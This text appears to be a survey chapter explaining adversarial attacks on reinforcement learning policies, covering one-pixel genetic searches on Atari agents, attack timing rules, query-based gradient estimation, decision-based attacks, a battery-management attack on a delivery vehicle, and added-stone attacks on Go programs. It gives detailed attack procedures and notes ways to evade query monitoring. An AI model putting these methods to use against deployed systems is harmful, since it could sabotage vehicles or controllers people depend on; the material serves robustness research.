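The attacker can't work out which pixel to change from the objective alone, because pixel positions are whole numbers and, without the weights, there is no gradient to guide the choice. Qu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a small population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best. Each candidate gives the column, row and new brightness of every pixel to be changed, so a candidate for *n* pixels consists of 3*n* numbers.

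1. The attacker starts with a population of ten candidates.
2. They apply each candidate to the frame, query the victim policy and compute *f* from the scores that come back.
3. In selection, candidates with a higher *f* become the parents of the next round.
4. In crossover, two parents exchange some of their numbers. Parents (20, 61, 230) and (23, 58, 90), for example, could produce the candidate (20, 58, 230).
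5. In mutation, the attacker changes some numbers at random, perhaps turning that candidate into (21, 58, 215).
6. The attacker returns to step 2 with the new candidates. They stop early if any candidate's *f* rises above zero, and otherwise give up after 400 evaluations of the policy.

The limit of 400 allows 40 rounds if every round tests ten new candidates. Most studies of one-pixel attacks on images instead use differential evolution, a close relative that creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third.

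Selection helps only if candidates similar to a good one also tend to be good. This is plausible for an Atari policy because the first layer of a DQN processes the frame in overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Neighbouring pixels therefore feed many of the same units, and moving the altered pixel by one place often changes the scores only a little. When several pixels are altered, crossover can also combine two changes that each raised *f* without flipping the action.

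A frame has 7,056 pixels, and each can take any of 255 other grey levels, so there are about 1.8 million possible one-pixel perturbations. The attacker tries at most 400 of them, or one in 4,500. There are about 1.6 trillion possible two-pixel perturbations.

A flip therefore shows that a perturbation can change the action, but not always that it is the smallest one that can. A one-pixel flip changes the fewest pixels possible, but because the search stops at the first success, a smaller change to the same pixel, or to another one, might have been enough. A two-pixel flip doesn't rule out that one pixel would have worked, and a failed search may have missed the right pixel. An attacker could settle the one-pixel case by trying all 1.8 million possible changes. At 10,000 evaluations a second, that would take three minutes per frame, which is far too slow during a game but feasible for someone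 testing a policy. Trying every two-pixel change would take about five years per frame.

### Starting from the last success

An attacker can save queries with a warm start, which begins the search on each new frame from the solution for the previous attacked frame. Consecutive frames of an Atari game look alike, so a pixel that flipped the action on one frame has a good chance of flipping it, or coming close, on the next. If it works immediately, the search ends in its first round, after at most ten queries instead of up to 400. The benefit should shrink when the attacked frames are far apart. For example, a pixel that worked because it was near the ball may have no effect once the ball has crossed the screen.

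Qu and two of his earlier co-authors studied such shortcuts in *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021). They point out that earlier attacks on selected pixels and frames treated each frame separately, and they compare three ways of carrying information from earlier frames into the genetic search. One reuses an earlier case, and the other two use random projections and principal components (the few directions in which a set of data varies most). Across four trained policies and six Atari games, the transfers often cut the computing time to nearly zero.

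The attacker has to finish querying before the policy makes its next move. An Atari policy that makes 15 moves a second allows 67 milliseconds for this. Fitting 400 queries into that time leaves at most 0.17 milliseconds for each, which is too short to send them over a network one at a time. An attacker who runs a copy of the policy could test ten candidates together, which would allow 1.7 milliseconds for each batch.

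The attacker would need a copy of the policy to query repeatedly, because during a game a policy normally evaluates each observation only once before acting. The access that Qu and colleagues assume therefore better fits someone who can run the policy without seeing its parameters, such as a customer or an outside tester, than someone who intercepts a camera feed.

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, object that existing attacks are either too slow to work in real time or have to modify past observations. The second objection matters because the policy acts on a stack of four frames, and an attacker who can alter only the incoming frame can't change the three that the victim's program has already stored. A pixel added to the newest frame stays in the stack for the next three decisions unless the program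 drops it, and may affect those decisions too. Qu and colleagues don't specify which of the four frames their attacker changes.

### When to strike

Most moments in a game matter little. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a game of Pong. At step 84, the policy had to move its paddle up right away, and a small perturbation made it move down and miss the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did no harm.

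It is hard to find the set of steps at which a limited number of strikes would lower the return most, because an episode of *L* steps has 2ᴸ possible sets and each strike changes what the policy sees afterwards. Lin and colleagues therefore use a simple rule, which they call the strategically timed attack. At every step, they subtract the probability of the policy's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one, and they strike when the difference reaches a threshold. When a trained policy strongly prefers one action, taking a different one will probably lower the return. For a DQN, they first turn the Q-values into probabilities with softmax.

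Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who has the policy's weights. At the chosen steps, the attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's method to push the policy into its least preferred action, and stops once the largest change to any pixel is below 0.007, or about two grey levels. They tested policies trained with DQN and A3C on five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. Attacking at 25% of the steps, on average, lowered the return as much as attacking at every step. Only the perturbation needs the weights, so an attacker with score access can apply the same timing rule using one query per step.

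Qu and colleagues use a similar rule based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. For *k* actions with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the normalised entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln *k*

*H* is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when all actions are equally likely. For a frame where the four actions have probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the sum in brackets is −0.168, and dividing 0.168 by ln 4 = 1.386 gives *H* = 0.12. For a second frame with probabilities (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22), *H* is 0.997. The attacker changes a frame only when *H* is below a threshold, so they would attack the first frame and skip the second.

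The frames this rule selects are usually the hardest to flip. The first policy output above has a margin of 0.96, and the second has a margin of 0.02. An attacker who wanted as many flips as possible would choose the uncertain frames, where flips do little damage. It is surprising that so few strikes are enough, because the perturbations have to overturn decisions the policy was confident about.

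The two timing rules often agree, but not always. Here are two frames from a game with three actions:

| Action probabilities | Most minus least preferred | Normalised entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The entropy rule ranks the first frame higher because the policy gives the third action almost no probability, while Lin and colleagues' rule ranks the second higher. The second seems the better target for Qu and colleagues' attack, because their attacker accepts any other action, and the easiest one to reach in the first frame is rated nearly as highly as the policy's top action. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by targeting the lowest-rated action. An attacker with access to the scores could do the same by changing the objective to the lowest-rated action's score minus the highest of the others,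 though this difference would usually be harder to raise above zero.

Both rules can also misjudge a frame when the game has duplicate actions. The usual version of Pong has six actions, and two of them, "right" and "right with the fire button", move the paddle the same way. A policy that strongly favors moving right may split its probability between them, say 0.49 each, with 0.005 for each of the other four actions. The entropy is then 0.45 instead of close to 0, although the moment may be decisive. If the attacker changes that frame, the easiest flip is from one "right" to the other, which has no effect on the game.

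For a DQN, the entropy also depends on the scale of the rewards. The Q-values of 1.00 and 0.92 from the earlier example give an entropy of 0.999. If the game awarded 50 times as many points for everything, the best way to play would be the same, but the Q-values would be 50 and 46, and the entropy would fall to 0.13. Therefore, no fixed threshold can suit every policy and game. In their one-pixel experiments, Qu and colleagues attacked the frames whose entropy was below the mean, which adjusts the threshold to each policy.

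A later paper, *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, criticises such rules of thumb for lacking a theoretical basis and proposes an alternative for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as motor forces instead of items on a list. A simpler option, which needs no scores, is to attack every *n*th frame. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for policies that plan with a learned model of their environment, includes such attacks to test whether occasional disturbances build up in the policy's memory.

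Lin and colleagues also tried to use a series of flips to steer the policy towards a future game situation chosen by the attacker, which they call the enchanting attack. They train a network to predict the frames that would follow a given sequence of actions. The attacker generates 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target, draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats the process. The attacker then perturbs the input so that the policy takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the next frame. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the target was fewer than 40 steps ahead. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. This is better evidence of control over a policy than the delayed flips of Zhao and colleagues in the previous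 section, but the attacker needs the weights and has to intervene at every step.

### What happened to the returns

Qu and colleagues tested policies trained with four algorithms, one of them DQN, on six Atari games. They report several striking results:

- In Breakout, changing one pixel in each attacked frame cut returns by more than half. All four policies did significantly worse.
- In Qbert, changing two pixels took the DQN policy's return from 10,000 to 0.
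- In Breakout, attacking about six frames in a game, or 1% of them, took the DQN policy's return from 224 to 13.7.

In Qbert, a player scores by hopping onto the cubes of a pyramid to change their colour. A return of zero means that the policy never made a scoring hop, so it probably fell off the pyramid or got stuck. In Breakout, the player gets five balls and loses one with every miss, so six well-timed errors, about one per ball, could end the game. Errors are easier to recover from in many real tasks, but harder in some. A warehouse robot that turns the wrong way can turn back, but a car that does so at speed may be unable to recover.

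These results concern the return, so they partly answer the objection that a flip may be harmless. Some flips may have done nothing, or even helped, but enough did harm to ruin the game. The result depends on the victim policy, and DQN policies were also more vulnerable in several earlier experiments. Huang and colleagues found this in three of their four games, and Lin and colleagues in most of theirs, with Pong as the exception. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger policies may be more robust in general, because A3C usually plays Atari games better than DQN, but this is little more than a guess when only two algorithms are compared.

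Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020) later described the attack in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* as perturbing a single pixel in a few selected frames. They trained policies to widen the gap that *f* targets between actions.

### How small is one pixel?

In their abstract, Qu and colleagues describe the one-pixel attack on Breakout as modifying 0.01% of the input. One pixel out of 84 × 84 = 7,056 is 0.014%, so the figure is based on a single frame, but the policy receives four frames at a time. Changing the pixel in one frame alters one of 28,224 numbers, or 0.0035%, while changing the same pixel in all four alters four numbers, or 0.014% again.

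The number of pixels changed doesn't measure how much each one changes. The search may set a pixel to any brightness, so it can turn black into white. The comparison below uses the earlier scale from 0 to 1 and sets the most extreme one-pixel attack against a change of 0.001 to every input.

| Perturbation | Inputs changed | Summed change | Euclidean length | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
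| One pixel in one frame, black to white | **1** | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| The same pixel in all four frames | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Every input by 0.001 | 28,224 | 28.2 | **0.168** | **0.001** |

The single-pixel change is far smaller than the even change by the first two measures but far larger by the last two. Someone watching the screen could notice a white dot on a black background but could not see the even change. A detector that looks for isolated bright pixels might also catch the dot, and Morshed and colleagues list anomaly detection and the restoration of altered pixels among the defences for image classifiers. In Breakout or Pong, however, a careless filter could delete the ball, which covers only a few pixels of the shrunken frame.

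Changing one pixel may be enough partly because the policy may treat a bright dot in the right place as an object in the game, as with Huang and colleagues' fake ball in Pong. A person would be fooled too if the dot had the ball's size and colour. In that case the attack exploits how little information the picture contains, as well as any weakness peculiar to neural networks. This explanation would be less convincing for a one-pixel flip on a high-resolution camera image.

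An attacker who could alter only the Atari screen would have to change a block of roughly two by two pixels and account for the blurring that occurs when the image is shrunk.

### Few-pixel attacks since then

Recent research on few-pixel attacks has mostly dealt with image classifiers. Morshed and colleagues analyse 32 studies from October 2017 to February 2026, but they only accepted work on computer-vision tasks such as classification and segmentation, so their review can't show how often anyone has tried these attacks on policies. Two of the newer image attacks would remove limitations of the genetic search if they worked on policies.

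The first, *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), searches more systematically. It uses a substitute network to rank the pixels by how promising they seem, then goes through them one at a time, querying the victim and keeping only changes that bring the attack closer to success. The search ends when no further change to any single pixel would help, which is a stronger guarantee than a genetic algorithm offers. The result may still not be the smallest possible change, since changing two pixels together might do better. An attacker targeting a policy would need both queries and a substitute, which combines the access assumed in this section and the previous one.

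The second method doesn't need scores. If a query returns only the chosen action, the attacker can't compute *f*, so the genetic search can't rank candidates and guesses at random until one works. *RLGPA* (2026) describes an alternative for images, which the earlier attacks Pointwise and SparseEvo also use. The attacker starts with an input that already fools the model, however large the change, and restores pixels to their original values as long as the model remains fooled. Each query only has to reveal whether the model is still fooled. *RLGPA* adds a reinforcement learning program that decides how many pixels to restore at a time and by which method.

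An attacker could run the same search against a policy by starting with a frame from another moment in the game that makes the policy choose a different action. Restoring pixels would then shrink the difference step by step. So few-pixel attacks may not always need action scores, even though Qu and colleagues' search does. But the search would take many queries per frame, and success on still images doesn't guarantee that it would finish before the policy acts.

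Newer attacks on policies limit their perturbations or queries in other ways. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks robot policies and uses a soft mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1, to scale down the parts of a perturbation that contribute little. *SEBA* (2025) trains a network to produce perturbations for whole frames. Training took 400,000 queries to the victim policy, after which the attack needs none. Against policies trained with Rainbow, it lowered the return in Freeway from 34 to 10 and in Alien from 8,858 to 982.

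At its limit of 400 queries per frame, Qu and colleagues' genetic search would use the same 400,000 queries on 1,000 frames. Attacking six frames in a game takes no more than 2,400 queries, plus one for every frame whose entropy the attacker checks. The search needs far fewer queries than a trained generator when the attacker targets only a few frames. The generator better suits an attacker who wants to disturb the policy for hours or can't query it during play.

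## Estimating a policy's gradient from its answers

The genetic search in the previous section uses the policy's scores to rank guesses. An attacker with the same access can instead estimate the gradient by slightly changing each input value in turn and recording how the scores change. Xiao and colleagues tried this in 2019 on policies that play Atari games, control simulated robots and drive a simulated car. The method doesn't require the policy's weights or a substitute policy, but estimating a single gradient can take tens of thousands of queries.

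### Two queries for every input

The attacker wants the gradient of the cross-entropy loss *J*, which FGSM uses and which anyone can compute from the scores. To find how *J* depends on input *i*, they query the policy once with that input raised by a small step *h* and once with it lowered by *h*. If *J*′, *J*″ and *J*‴ are the first three derivatives with respect to that input, Taylor's formula gives

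*J*(raised) = *J* + *hJ*′ + (*h*²/2)*J*″ + (*h*³/6)*J*‴ + …

*J*(lowered) = *J* − *hJ*′ + (*h*²/2)*J*″ − (*h*³/6)*J*‴ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels *J* and *J*″. Dividing what remains by 2*h* gives the two-sided finite difference:

*J*′ ≈ (*J*(raised) − *J*(lowered)) / 2*h*

The error of the two-sided estimate is about *h*²/6 times *J*‴. A one-sided estimate, which compares the raised input with the original, needs half as many queries, but its error shrinks only in proportion to *h*. For the function *x*³ at *x* = 1, where the true slope is 3, a step of 0.1 gives a two-sided estimate of 3.01 and a one-sided estimate of 3.31.

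Very small steps make the difference between the two answers hard to distinguish from rounding error. If the slope is 0.001 and *h* is 0.0001, the answers differ by 0.0000002, which is close to the rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number near 1. Rounding pixels to 256 grey levels would also erase a step that small. FGSM tolerates moderate errors because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the signs most likely to be wrong belong to entries near zero, which matter least.

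At two queries per input, estimating one gradient for a DQN with 28,224 inputs takes 56,448 queries. Xiao and colleagues give 14,112, the number for a single 84 × 84 image.

### Searching near the large entries

Most of those queries go to pixels that hardly affect the decision. Xiao and colleagues argue that large gradient entries tend to lie close together, because many networks process an image in patches. In their adaptive sampling, the attacker first measures the gradient at random pixels. The attacker then keeps the pixels where the gradient's absolute value reaches a threshold θ, measures their neighbours, and repeats these two steps for a fixed number of rounds. The attacker treats the gradient as zero at every unmeasured pixel.

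Ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image, 20 rounds about 2,040, 40 rounds about 3,510 and 100 rounds about 5,930. At two queries per pixel, ten rounds measure only about 9% of the image.

Xiao and colleagues prove that this beats random sampling if the neighbours of large-gradient pixels have large gradients more often than pixels in general. For example, if 10% of all pixels have gradients that reach θ, more than 10% of these neighbours must too. This condition is easy to meet if gradients cluster at all, but their illustration of clustering comes from an image classifier rather than a policy.

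They also prove that the error, summed over all inputs, is at most the number of large entries times a measurement error proportional to *h*², plus the number of remaining inputs times θ. This bound assumes that the search found every large entry, but the search can miss a whole cluster if none of the random starting pixels lands in or next to it. The proof also assumes a smooth function, while a network of rectifier units has kinks.

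Even when it applies, the bound can be loose. If 500 of the 7,056 pixels reach a threshold of 0.001, the other 6,556 could still add up to an error of almost 6.6, which may exceed the combined size of the 500 large entries. FGSM doesn't change a pixel whose estimated gradient is zero, so each missed entry reduces the attack's effect by ε times the entry's absolute size. Whether the attack still succeeds depends on how concentrated the victim's gradients are, which only an experiment can determine.

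### Reusing one perturbation

At 10,000 evaluations a second, the attacker could make about 670 queries in the 67 milliseconds between an Atari policy's moves. Ten rounds of adaptive sampling would take 0.12 seconds, a full gradient for one frame 1.4 seconds, and a gradient for the whole stack 5.6 seconds. These all take longer than the gap between moves, so Xiao and colleagues rate both adaptive sampling and full gradient estimation as too slow for real time when the attacker starts over on every frame. In their closing discussion, they nevertheless suggest that finite differences can be faster than FGSM because they avoid the backward pass. This seems inconsistent with their ratings, which class FGSM as fast enough.

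They get around the problem by estimating gradients on some of the first *k* frames, averaging them, computing one perturbation from the average, and adding it to every later frame. The attack needs no queries after that, and they consider it fast enough.

The attack saves more queries by using only a fifth of the first *k* frames, those whose Q-values vary most between actions. With *k* = 60, that leaves 12 frames. Ten rounds of adaptive sampling on each would take about 14,800 queries, compared with 846,720 for full finite differences on all 60.

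Xiao and colleagues justify the choice with a proof that attacking high-variance frames lowers the expected return more. The proof assumes that a flip lowers the return more where the Q-values vary more, which can fail in the same way as the entropy rule in the previous section. It also covers attacks on the high-variance frames themselves, whereas here the attacker only uses those frames to get gradients for a perturbation added to other frames. The experiments support the choice better, since perturbations from high-variance frames did more damage in the driving task than those from low-variance frames.

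The number of frames needed varied by task. Ten were enough in Pong. In the driving task, ten were too few, but 60 worked reasonably well. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, 160 worked better than ten or 60.

### The driving experiments

The car drives in TORCS, a racing simulator. Its policy is a DQN with nine actions, which combine steering left, right or straight with accelerating, braking or neither. It earned a return of 1,720.8 when undisturbed.

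In the driving experiments, the attacker could change each input value by up to 0.05 or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 or 26 grey levels. Xiao and colleagues allowed only a tenth as much on Atari, so we can learn little from the driving results about changes too faint to see. The driving network has 12 input channels, which would fit four colour frames. Measuring every input value separately would then take 169,344 queries, so the 14,112 in the table must count each pixel position once rather than once per channel.

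| Attack | What it uses | Queries per image | Fast enough for real time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Weights | One pass forward, one back | Yes |
| Finite differences, every frame | Scores | 14,112 | No |
| Adaptive sampling, every frame | Scores | About 1,230 to 6,090 | No |
| Either estimate, reused | Scores | None after the first frames | Yes |

Finite differences and perturbations from a substitute trained to imitate the victim both lowered the car's return more than FGSM perturbations transferred from a separately trained substitute. Adaptive sampling lowered the return about as much as full finite differences at both budgets, with less than half the queries, so the entries it missed seem to have mattered little here.

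The reused perturbation was nearly as effective as its white-box counterpart, which averages true gradients over the same frames. Fixed random noise added in the same way was not effective, so the estimated direction contributed to the effect. Xiao and colleagues show the returns under attack only in charts, so it is easier to rank the attacks than to measure the differences between them.

### A controller with seven inputs

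Plain finite differences need few queries when the policy reads a few sensor values instead of an image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, attacked a DQN that helps manage the battery of an electric delivery vehicle with a small fuel engine for recharging. The DQN has seven inputs (travel time, distance covered, battery charge, fuel used, two position coordinates, and the current estimate of the trip's length), so estimating one gradient takes 14 queries, two per input.

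The policy has five actions, which change the trip estimate by −10, −5, 0, +5 or +10. The vehicle starts its engine when the battery falls below

100% × (1 − 0.9 × distance covered / estimated trip length)

with a cap of 60%. After 30 miles of an estimated 50, this threshold is 46%. If the attacker gets the policy to raise the estimate to 60, it becomes 55%, and a vehicle with half its charge left starts burning fuel.

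Wang and colleagues replayed 52 recorded trips in simulation. FGSM performed nearly the same with a gradient estimated by finite differences, using a step of 0.0001, as with the true gradient. Perturbations from substitute policies did less damage, though most still did more than random noise.

On one 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, a perturbation computed with the Euclidean version of FGSM (ε = 0.05) made the vehicle burn 2.65 litres. On a 50-mile trip, the policy should have raised its estimate near the end to keep the battery above 10%, but FGSM with ε = 0.02 made it lower the estimate.

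Tampering is also easier to spot when there are few inputs. The version that limits the sum of the changes was the most effective in most cases, but it puts the whole budget into one sensor. At ε = 0.05, this moves a single reading by 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, about a third of its range, which Wang and colleagues note is much easier to detect.

### Random search with scores

An attacker may not need the gradient. In SimBA, a method for attacking image classifiers, the attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as the brightness of a single pixel, and tries a step one way. If the original label's score falls, the attacker keeps the step. Otherwise they try the opposite step, then another direction if that fails too.

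The earlier policy has two actions, three inputs, a margin of 0.08 and a margin gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). Suppose the attacker changes one input at a time in steps of 0.11. Raising the second input cuts the margin to 0.058, so they keep the change. Raising the third input increases the margin, but lowering it cuts the margin to 0.047. Raising the first input also increases the margin, but lowering it takes the margin to −0.008, which flips the action. The attack took five queries after the first one, while finite differences would have used six just to measure the gradient. The attacker saves more queries as the number of inputs grows, if the action flips long before they have tried them all.

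Square Attack adds squares of different sizes and colours at random positions and also keeps those that help. Each square changes many neighbouring pixels together, which works well against networks that process images in patches.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares both attacks with its own method, RIBA, on image classifiers. For each image, RIBA trains a small network to predict how well a perturbation will work, and uses the predictions to choose what to try next. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack, with the success rate in brackets. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels in colour, and ImageNet images are much larger.

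| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 233 (99.8%) | 1,567 (84.8%) | 1,154 (80.4%) |
| Square Attack | 147 (100%) | 221 (99.6%) | 204 (99.9%) |
| RIBA | 107 (100%) | 239 (99.2%) | 311 (100%) |

A full finite-difference gradient on a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries, and all three attacks usually finish in far fewer. The averages exclude failed attacks, which makes SimBA look better on ImageNet than it should. They also don't show that some images take far more queries than most. Half of Square Attack's successes against Inception-v3 took 31 queries or fewer, but the hardest 5% of images averaged 2,779.

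The classifiers in the table were not trained to resist attacks. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that was, RIBA succeeded on only 18% of images and averaged 1,117 queries when it succeeded. PGD, which had full access to the gradient, also succeeded on 18%.

The number of queries may differ for policies. On simulated robots that act on camera images, *SEBA* reports 400 queries per step for SimBA and 202 for Square Attack. These searches are also hard to speed up by testing many inputs at once, because each attempt builds on the last. RIBA can test inputs in batches. With 64 perturbations per batch, it needed about 13 batches per CIFAR-10 image, though more queries in total. An attacker working during a game would still have to train RIBA between steps.

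### When the policy returns only its action

Finite differences fail when the attacker sees only the policy's action. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) explains that a small change in the input usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the measured difference is zero. The attacker can instead start from an input that already flips the action and work back towards the original, as in the pixel-restoring attacks of the previous section.

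Suppose a policy has one input, the distance from the paddle to the ball. At 0.20 it stays put, and at 1.00 it moves right. It switches at 0.47, but the attacker doesn't know this. They test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the switch, and repeat:

| Query | Distance tested | Action | The switch lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Right | 0.20 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | Stay | 0.40 and 0.60 |
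| 3 | 0.50 | Right | 0.40 and 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.45 | Stay | 0.45 and 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.475 | Right | 0.45 and 0.475 |
| 6 | 0.4625 | Stay | 0.4625 and 0.475 |

After six queries, the attacker has a perturbation of 0.275 that flips the action, and the switch itself is at just over 0.27. Each further query halves the uncertainty. However, bisection finds only one switch. The attacker would not notice if the policy also moved right between 0.28 and 0.31, and a smaller perturbation, below 0.20 where they haven't looked, might also flip the action.

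With thousands of input values, a straight line back to the original will rarely cross the boundary between two actions at its nearest point, so the attacker has to move along the boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) does this with the Boundary Attack, which proposes random moves that bring the input closer to the original and keeps those that preserve the flip. According to the Bethge Lab, the attack's median perturbation on image classifiers was always within a factor of two of the best gradient-based attack's. It also worked on a classifier whose defence hides the gradient without making the network more robust, so it can expose weaknesses that gradient attacks miss.

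The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected move. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well:

1. The attacker blends the original with more and more random noise until the decision changes.
2. They bisect towards the original and stop just on the flipped side of the boundary.
3. They add many tiny random perturbations of equal length to this point, one at a time, and record whether each result is flipped.
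4. They average the perturbations, counting the flipped ones as positive and the others as negative. The average approximates the direction that leads most directly away from the original decision.
5. They take a step in that direction, halving it if necessary until the result is flipped, and return to step 2.

The average is informative because the point lies on the boundary, where about half of the perturbations give each answer. The parts of the perturbations that run along the boundary tend to cancel, while the parts that point across it add up. Far from the boundary, every perturbation would give the same answer.

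For the three-input policy, suppose the attacker starts by raising the second input by 1, which flips the action. Bisection reduces this change to 0.40. If the estimated direction is accurate, one step of length 0.40 followed by another bisection gives a perturbation of length 0.177, and a second round gives 0.156. The smallest possible length, from the linear formula, is 0.146.

Chen and colleagues use 100 direction queries in the first round and 100√*t* in round *t*, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. The table gives the median Euclidean length of the perturbations they found for image classifiers with pixel values from 0 to 1.

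| Queries | CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Boundary Attack | ImageNet, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

A perturbation of length 0.56, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than three grey levels. Forcing a particular label was much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's targeted perturbations still had a median length of 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

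No published work appears to test either attack on a reinforcement learning policy, although Schott and colleagues include the Boundary Attack and some of its successors in their survey of attacks on deep reinforcement learning. The method should carry over to a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action, because a classifier picks its label the same way.

A policy that samples its actions would be harder to attack this way, because one unlucky sampled action can send the bisection into the wrong half. The attacker could repeat each query and count the actions, which would also let them estimate the probabilities, a noisy form of score access. But near the boundary, telling a probability of 0.50 from 0.48 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 10,000 repeats.

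### Noticing the queries

All of these attacks send the victim many nearly identical inputs, which an operator could look for. Chen and colleagues point out that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud, which would block the less efficient attacks. Services also limit the rate of requests. Google's image service allowed 1,800 a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would have taken about 11 minutes, and the 56,448 queries for one DQN gradient would have taken about 31 minutes.

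Similarity between queries is not enough to reveal an attack on a policy, because consecutive frames of a game also look alike. Finite differences produce a more recognizable pattern of thousands of inputs that each differ from the same frame in a single number. A random search is harder to detect because it makes larger and more varied changes and may finish after a few hundred queries.

None of this helps if the attacker can query a copy that the operator doesn't monitor. Xiao and colleagues expect such access to become more realistic as consumer products start to include trained policies. Someone who buys the product could record frames from it, query its policy without limit, and compute one perturbation to reuse on another unit, which would receive no extra queries. This works only if both units run the same policy. If the manufacturer has retrained it in the meantime, the copy is only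 a substitute, and the attack again depends on whether the perturbation transfers.

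## Go programs misled by one or two added stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. Unlike a pixel, which can change by a tiny amount, a stone is either present or absent, and anyone can see it. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore judged a change by its effect on the game. They added one or two stones that made almost no difference to who was winning, then checked whether the program still played well.

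The Go programs under attack play better than people do, so a human referee can't simply declare a move wrong. Much of the attack method deals with this problem.

### A network that guides a search

The programs follow AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns board games by playing against itself. Its policy-value network takes a position and returns a probability for every move and a value, which estimates the chance that the player to move will win. A program can play the most probable move immediately or first run a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a promising line of moves, uses the network to evaluate the position it reaches, and updates the estimates for the moves that led there.

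To decide which move to explore, the search adds a bonus to each move's average value so far. In its usual form, the bonus is

*c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the number that have tried any move from the same position, and *c* is a constant.

The search can take a long time to try a good move if the network gives it a very low probability. Suppose the network gives a bad move a probability of 0.9 and the winning move 0.001, and their estimated values are equal. The search tries the winning move only after simulating the bad move about 900 times, because 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. A search of 50 simulations would never try the winning move unless those simulations lowered the bad move's estimated value enough.

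Gradient attacks don't carry over directly to Go programs, because the network's inputs are discrete. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, takes 17 grids of zeros and ones as input, 6,137 numbers in total. Sixteen of the grids record where each player's stones stood in the eight latest positions. An attacker can't change one of these numbers by a small amount such as 0.003, and can't set them independently because together they have to describe a possible game. If no stones are captured, adding one black and one white stone as two extra moves changes 16 of the numbers, two for each of the eight positions.

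### When an added stone changes nothing

Lan and colleagues treat a position *s* as the list of moves that led to it, and create the perturbed position *s*′ by adding two moves to the end. The two-stone attack adds one black stone and one white stone, while the one-stone attack adds one stone and a pass. The same player is to move in *s* and *s*′. The size of the perturbation is the number of moves added, much like the pixel counts used for Atari frames.

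A stronger program, which they call the examiner, checks that the added stones don't matter. It is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, running 800 simulations per position. If *V* is the examiner's estimate of the win rate for the player to move, the two positions count as equivalent when

|*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*′)| ≤ 0.1

In the two-stone attack, a useful black stone and an equally useful white stone could cancel out and leave the win rate unchanged, so each stone also has to pass the test by itself, with the same player to move. Lan and colleagues place stones only on points that the examiner's network assigns to one player with high confidence (at least 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1). A stone in such settled territory usually wastes a turn, and people can often see this quickly.

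A stone can be worth a few points even if adding it leaves the win rate steady, because those points barely change White's chances when White is already almost certain to win. Lan and colleagues show such a case, in which the added stone helps White a little and a person would have to count both territories to confirm that it doesn't change who wins.

The examiner can also make mistakes, especially when the target is KataGo itself and both use the same network. To help it, Lan and colleagues give it a hint, which is the best move it found in the original position. They force it to evaluate the perturbed position after that move, and use the higher of the two estimates:

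max(*V*(*s*′), 1 − *V*(*s*′ after the hinted move))

The subtraction is needed because the opponent moves next, so the win rate after the hinted move is the opponent's. If the examiner first estimates a win rate of 0.35, but estimates the opponent's at only 0.08 after the hinted move, the corrected estimate is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Without the hint, the search might not try the move even in 800 simulations if the added stones have lowered its probability to nearly zero.

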